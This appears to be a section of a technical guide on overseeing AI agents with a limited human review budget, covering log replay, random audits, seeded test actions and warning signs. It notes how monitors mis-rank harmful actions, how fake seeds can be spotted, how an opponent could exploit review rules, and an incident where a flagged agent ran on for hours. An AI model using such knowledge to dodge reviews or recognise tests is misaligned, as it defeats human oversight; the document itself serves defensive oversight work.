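### Replaying logged days

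To replay a day, the overseer converts each logged score into a value and adds up the 60 highest values to get the hindsight benchmark. Each candidate policy then receives the same actions in their original order and decides on each one without seeing later ones. The overseer should tune the policies on some days and compare them on others, because a policy's results on the days used to tune it will overstate its performance.

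Suppose the log covers 20 days like those in the running example, except that on two days all the $1,000 actions were among the last 100 actions of the day. The expected totals from earlier sections give these results against a benchmark of $24,000.

| Policy | Average over 20 days | Worse kind of day |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing with an even budget | $22,290 | $8,700 |
| Pacing with the 35 and 25 plan | $22,300 | $22,200 |
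| Yesterday's 50th-highest value as threshold | $22,540 | $22,000 |

The averages are within $250 of each other, but on its two worst days, even pacing loses nearly two-thirds of the benchmark. Looking only at when the budget runs out can hide this loss. On those days, it runs out only about 20 minutes before the end of an eight-hour day, but 17 of the $1,000 actions arrive after that. The replay should therefore also record the total value of the actions that arrive after the budget runs out.

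A short log may not contain the worst kind of day. A 20-day log has about a two-in-three chance of missing an event that happens one day in 50. The overseer can construct such days from logged ones by moving the most valuable actions to the end of the day or packing them into a single burst.

Replay assumes the same actions would have arrived under a different policy, which is never exactly true because agents act differently after a block. In the running example, reviewers block less than one action a day, so most of the log would probably stay the same unless an opponent is studying the review rule.

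A replay can also include reviewers' mistakes. Turan counts dangerous actions that the guard never sent to a human separately from those that a tired reviewer missed. In the running example, harmful actions would cost $40,000 a day without oversight, and the best 60 reviews prevent $24,000 of that loss. Another $6,000 comes from harmful actions that reviewers see but fail to catch, and the remaining $10,000 comes from actions that nobody reviews. Better displays or a second reviewer could reduce the $6,000 loss, but reducing the $10,000 loss takes more reviews or a better monitor.

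### Errors of ranking and errors of timing

A policy can fall short because it uses reviews too early or too late, or because the scores rank the wrong actions highest. Replaying the policy against a benchmark built from the same scores detects only timing errors.

Take the new tool from an earlier section, whose 40 daily actions are harmful 2% of the time although the monitor puts them in the bottom class. The overseer can compare three totals, all calculated from the true values:

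- the 60 most valuable actions by true value: $100,000;
- the 60 most valuable actions by monitor score: $24,000;
- the actions that the Budget-Ratio policy reviews: about $23,800.

Bad ranking loses $76,000 a day and bad timing loses about $200. A replay run on the assumption that the scores are accurate would put the policy at 99% of its benchmark. A better online algorithm could recover only the $200, because it changes when reviews are used, and the tool's actions appear not worth reviewing at any hour. An algorithm that learns from its reviews might detect the error, but it would then be correcting the ranking rather than the timing.

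*When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split for checks that AI agents carry out themselves, without a human reviewer. For example, an agent might be told to release an order once a supplier's website shows that the goods have passed inspection. It has to decide when to check the website, and it can make only a limited number of checks in a simulated week.

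The researchers compare a learned, fixed-threshold policy with two benchmarks. The greedy benchmark uses perfect information about which checks would help at the present step, but none about later steps. The hindsight benchmark selects the same number of checks using information about the whole week. Since the greedy benchmark makes no ranking errors, the gap between the two benchmarks measures the loss due to timing. The rest of the learned policy's shortfall comes mainly from ranking errors. The table gives the gaps in points on a 100-point score that penalises missed tasks and wrong actions.

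| Checks allowed a week | Total gap to hindsight | Timing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.57 | 0.63 | 3.94 |
| 21 | 7.94 | 0.28 | 7.66 |
| 42 | 7.41 | 0 | 7.41 |

Timing accounts for about 14% of the gap with 10 checks and 4% with 21. Timing matters only when there are more useful checks than the budget allows. In a separate test with 21 checks a week, Di and colleagues added 21 more opportunities for useful checks, and the timing gap rose from zero to 0.65 points.

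This split probably understates how much better timing can help a policy that ranks imperfectly. On another 30 simulated weeks with 10 checks each, the timing gap was 0.74 points, but a policy trained to imitate the hindsight schedule beat an otherwise identical one trained to imitate the greedy benchmark by 1.37 points. This may be because a policy that wastes some checks has more to gain from saving others.

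The greedy benchmark doesn't apply directly to an approval gate. When actions arrive one at a time, a greedy reviewer would check every action of any value and use up the budget early. The three totals above suit reviews better, but the overseer needs evidence about the true values to calculate them.

### Estimating what gets through

Because of selective feedback, targeted reviews can't show how much harm there is among the actions that the policy ignores. Random audits can, provided the overseer records each action's probability of being reviewed. Write *p*ᵢ for that probability, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is

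harmful actions in the stream ≈ sum of *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ over the reviewed actions

An action enters this sum with probability *p*ᵢ and adds *y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ when it does, so on average it contributes *y*ᵢ. The estimate is therefore right on average, however uneven the probabilities are, as long as none is zero. A harmful action certain to be reviewed counts once, and one with a 1-in-190 chance of review counts 190 times if it is reviewed. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harm they see, the overseer also divides by 0.8.

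An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one year. Suppose the overseer audits ten random actions a day from the 1,900 in the bottom two classes. These classes produce about ten harmful actions in 250 working days, and the audits would catch one about every 24 years. The yearly estimate would be zero in almost every year and about 240 in a year with a catch. A catch is therefore more useful as an alarm than as an estimate. If the scores are right, the chance of a catch in a given year is only about 4%, so the overseer should first suspect that the scores are wrong.

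Finding no harmful actions in a random sample is also weak evidence. Statisticians call the 3/*n* bound used earlier the rule of three. If a share *q* of actions is harmful, the chance that *n* random reviews find none is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. Reviewing 600 random actions would take the whole budget for ten days, and if none was harmful, the overseer could be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.5%, or ten harmful actions a day. The true rate in the running example is 0.016%, about 30 times lower. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action. If they recognise only 80%, the bound rises to about 0.6%.

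Random checks need far fewer reviews to find common failures than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question staff about AI-written work to see whether they understand it. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. For the new tool, with 2% of its actions harmful and a catch rate of 80%, it takes about 290 random reviews of that tool's actions to have the same chance of catching at least one harmful action.

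### Targeting and estimating together

Tax authorities face the same conflict between catching offenders and measuring the problem. The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate unpaid tax, and separately audits returns that look suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs.

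Their method predicts the underpayment on each return and sorts the returns into groups. It is more likely to pick groups with higher predicted underpayments, and it then picks returns at random within the chosen groups. Every return therefore has a known chance of being audited, so the weighted estimate applies. They simulated 600 audits a year on returns from 2006 to 2014, with results arriving a year late.

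| Policy | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted random groups | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Weighted random groups, more evenly spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The grouped method found almost as much tax as pure targeting, and the difference could have been due to chance. Pure targeting gave estimates that varied less but were consistently wrong. The grouped method removed nearly all of that systematic error, though any single estimate could still be far off.

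An overseer could copy this design by giving every low-score action a small, recorded chance of review. The estimates would be much less precise than the tax authority's, because harmful actions are much rarer than underpayment. Nearly half of the fully random audits led to an adjustment of at least $200, while an overseer would find harm in about one random review in 6,000.

Targeting audits where past errors occurred doesn't solve this, and it can make estimates less accurate after conditions change. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tests estimates that start from an automated prediction for every record and correct it with the weighted errors found in audits. In one synthetic case, the true outcomes changed while everything visible stayed the same. With about 100 audits of 4,000 records, the typical error was 15% larger when past errors guided the audits than when the audits were uniformly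 random. The researchers built that case to be difficult, but a new kind of attack could create similar conditions. Some audits should therefore stay uniformly random within the group of actions they cover.

### Seeded test actions

Measuring the catch rate requires actions that are known to be harmful. Replay and random audits cannot measure it, because a harmful action that a reviewer approves looks like a harmless one in the records. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend inserting known-bad outputs and replayed near misses into the approval stream. For cases drawn from past activity, they suggest establishing the right answer through an unhurried review, then comparing it with what people catch under their normal workload.

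The gate must discard a seeded action even if the reviewer approves it, and the overseer must leave seeds out of any estimate of real harm. Putting a seed directly in the review queue tests the reviewer, while putting it in the action stream before the monitor scores it tests the whole system, including whether the policy sends the seed to a human.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose the whole-system test for AI companies' own agents. They point to clinical laboratories in the United States, which must process some samples whose results are known but withheld from them, alongside real ones. Outside testers have seeded failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

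Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded actions. The usual 95% interval is

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.80 ± 0.08

so the true catch rate for such actions is probably between 72% and 88%. In the running example, that puts the benchmark anywhere from about $21,600 to $26,400 a day. Halving the width of the interval takes 400 seeds. Showing that the catch rate falls from 80% early in a shift to 60% late in it would take about 80 seeds in each period.

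Seeds also use up reviews. At two a day, 100 seeds take 50 working days, and each displaces a $100 review, for a total of $10,000. Learning the catch rate within a few weeks probably repays this, but the measured rate won't stay valid forever. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing coding agents resolved 27.8% of seeded silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

Airports have the most experience with seeding. Their X-ray machines add images of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. About 100 tests per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. As catch rates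 rose towards 90%, officers became harder to tell apart and the number of tests needed rose to 189. If poor scores have consequences for individuals, the recommended reliability is at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

Officers who did well on projected images also did better when people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But they caught a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so the seeded score was better for comparing officers than for predicting how many threats they would stop.

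One reason may be that some seeds look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images, and about a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. An overseer can make seeds harder to recognise by changing one detail of a real logged action, such as the destination of a file.

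Frequent seeds also make harmful actions seem more common, which changes how people look for them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Cancers stayed at about 1% of all cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The laboratory setting may explain part of the difference, but *The message matters* cites many experiments in which people miss more targets when targets are rare.

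In the running example, about 0.4% of the best 60 reviews involve a harmful action. Adding two seeds a day would raise that share to nearly 4%. Keeping the share at 1% would allow about one seed every three days, so collecting 100 seeds would take more than a year. If the overseer keeps seeding at a steady rate, any extra vigilance also helps catch real harm, and the measured rate remains relevant. A short burst of seeds would measure a level of attention that disappears when the test ends.

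### Signs of failure

Between formal tests, an overseer can watch for signs that one of the policy's assumptions no longer holds.

| Sign | Likely cause | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews run out early | More high-value actions than the log implied | The overseer knows the distribution |
| Reviews remain unused | The threshold is too high, or an expected busy period never came | The day follows its usual pattern |
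| The shadow price jumps | Many risky actions share a cause, or the monitor's scale has changed | Values are independent and scores keep their meaning |
| Review time falls | Reviewers are skimming, or the actions have become simpler | The catch rate and review length stay constant |
| Reviewers approve nearly everything, including seeds | Approval has become a habit | Reviewers stop most of the harm they see |
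| Reviewers miss more seeds late in a shift | Fatigue | The reviewer does not tire |
| Random audits find harm among low scores | The scores are wrong, or an opponent is exploiting the rule | The scores measure value, and the stream ignores the rule |

A sign of trouble is more serious under some policies than others. Running out of reviews an hour before the end of the day may be chance under a static threshold, but under the Budget-Ratio policy it suggests a real change or a software fault.

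Without seeds, a high approval rate is weak evidence of how well reviewers are working, since even a perfect reviewer would approve about 99.6% of the best 60 actions. If review time falls from eight minutes to four and reviewers still catch 80% of seeds, the organisation can review more actions in the same time. If they catch fewer, Reid and colleagues advise adding reviewers, slowing the agents or pausing low-priority ones.

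For actions that run before review, the overseer should also measure how long it takes someone to stop the harm. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent kept running for another two and a half hours.
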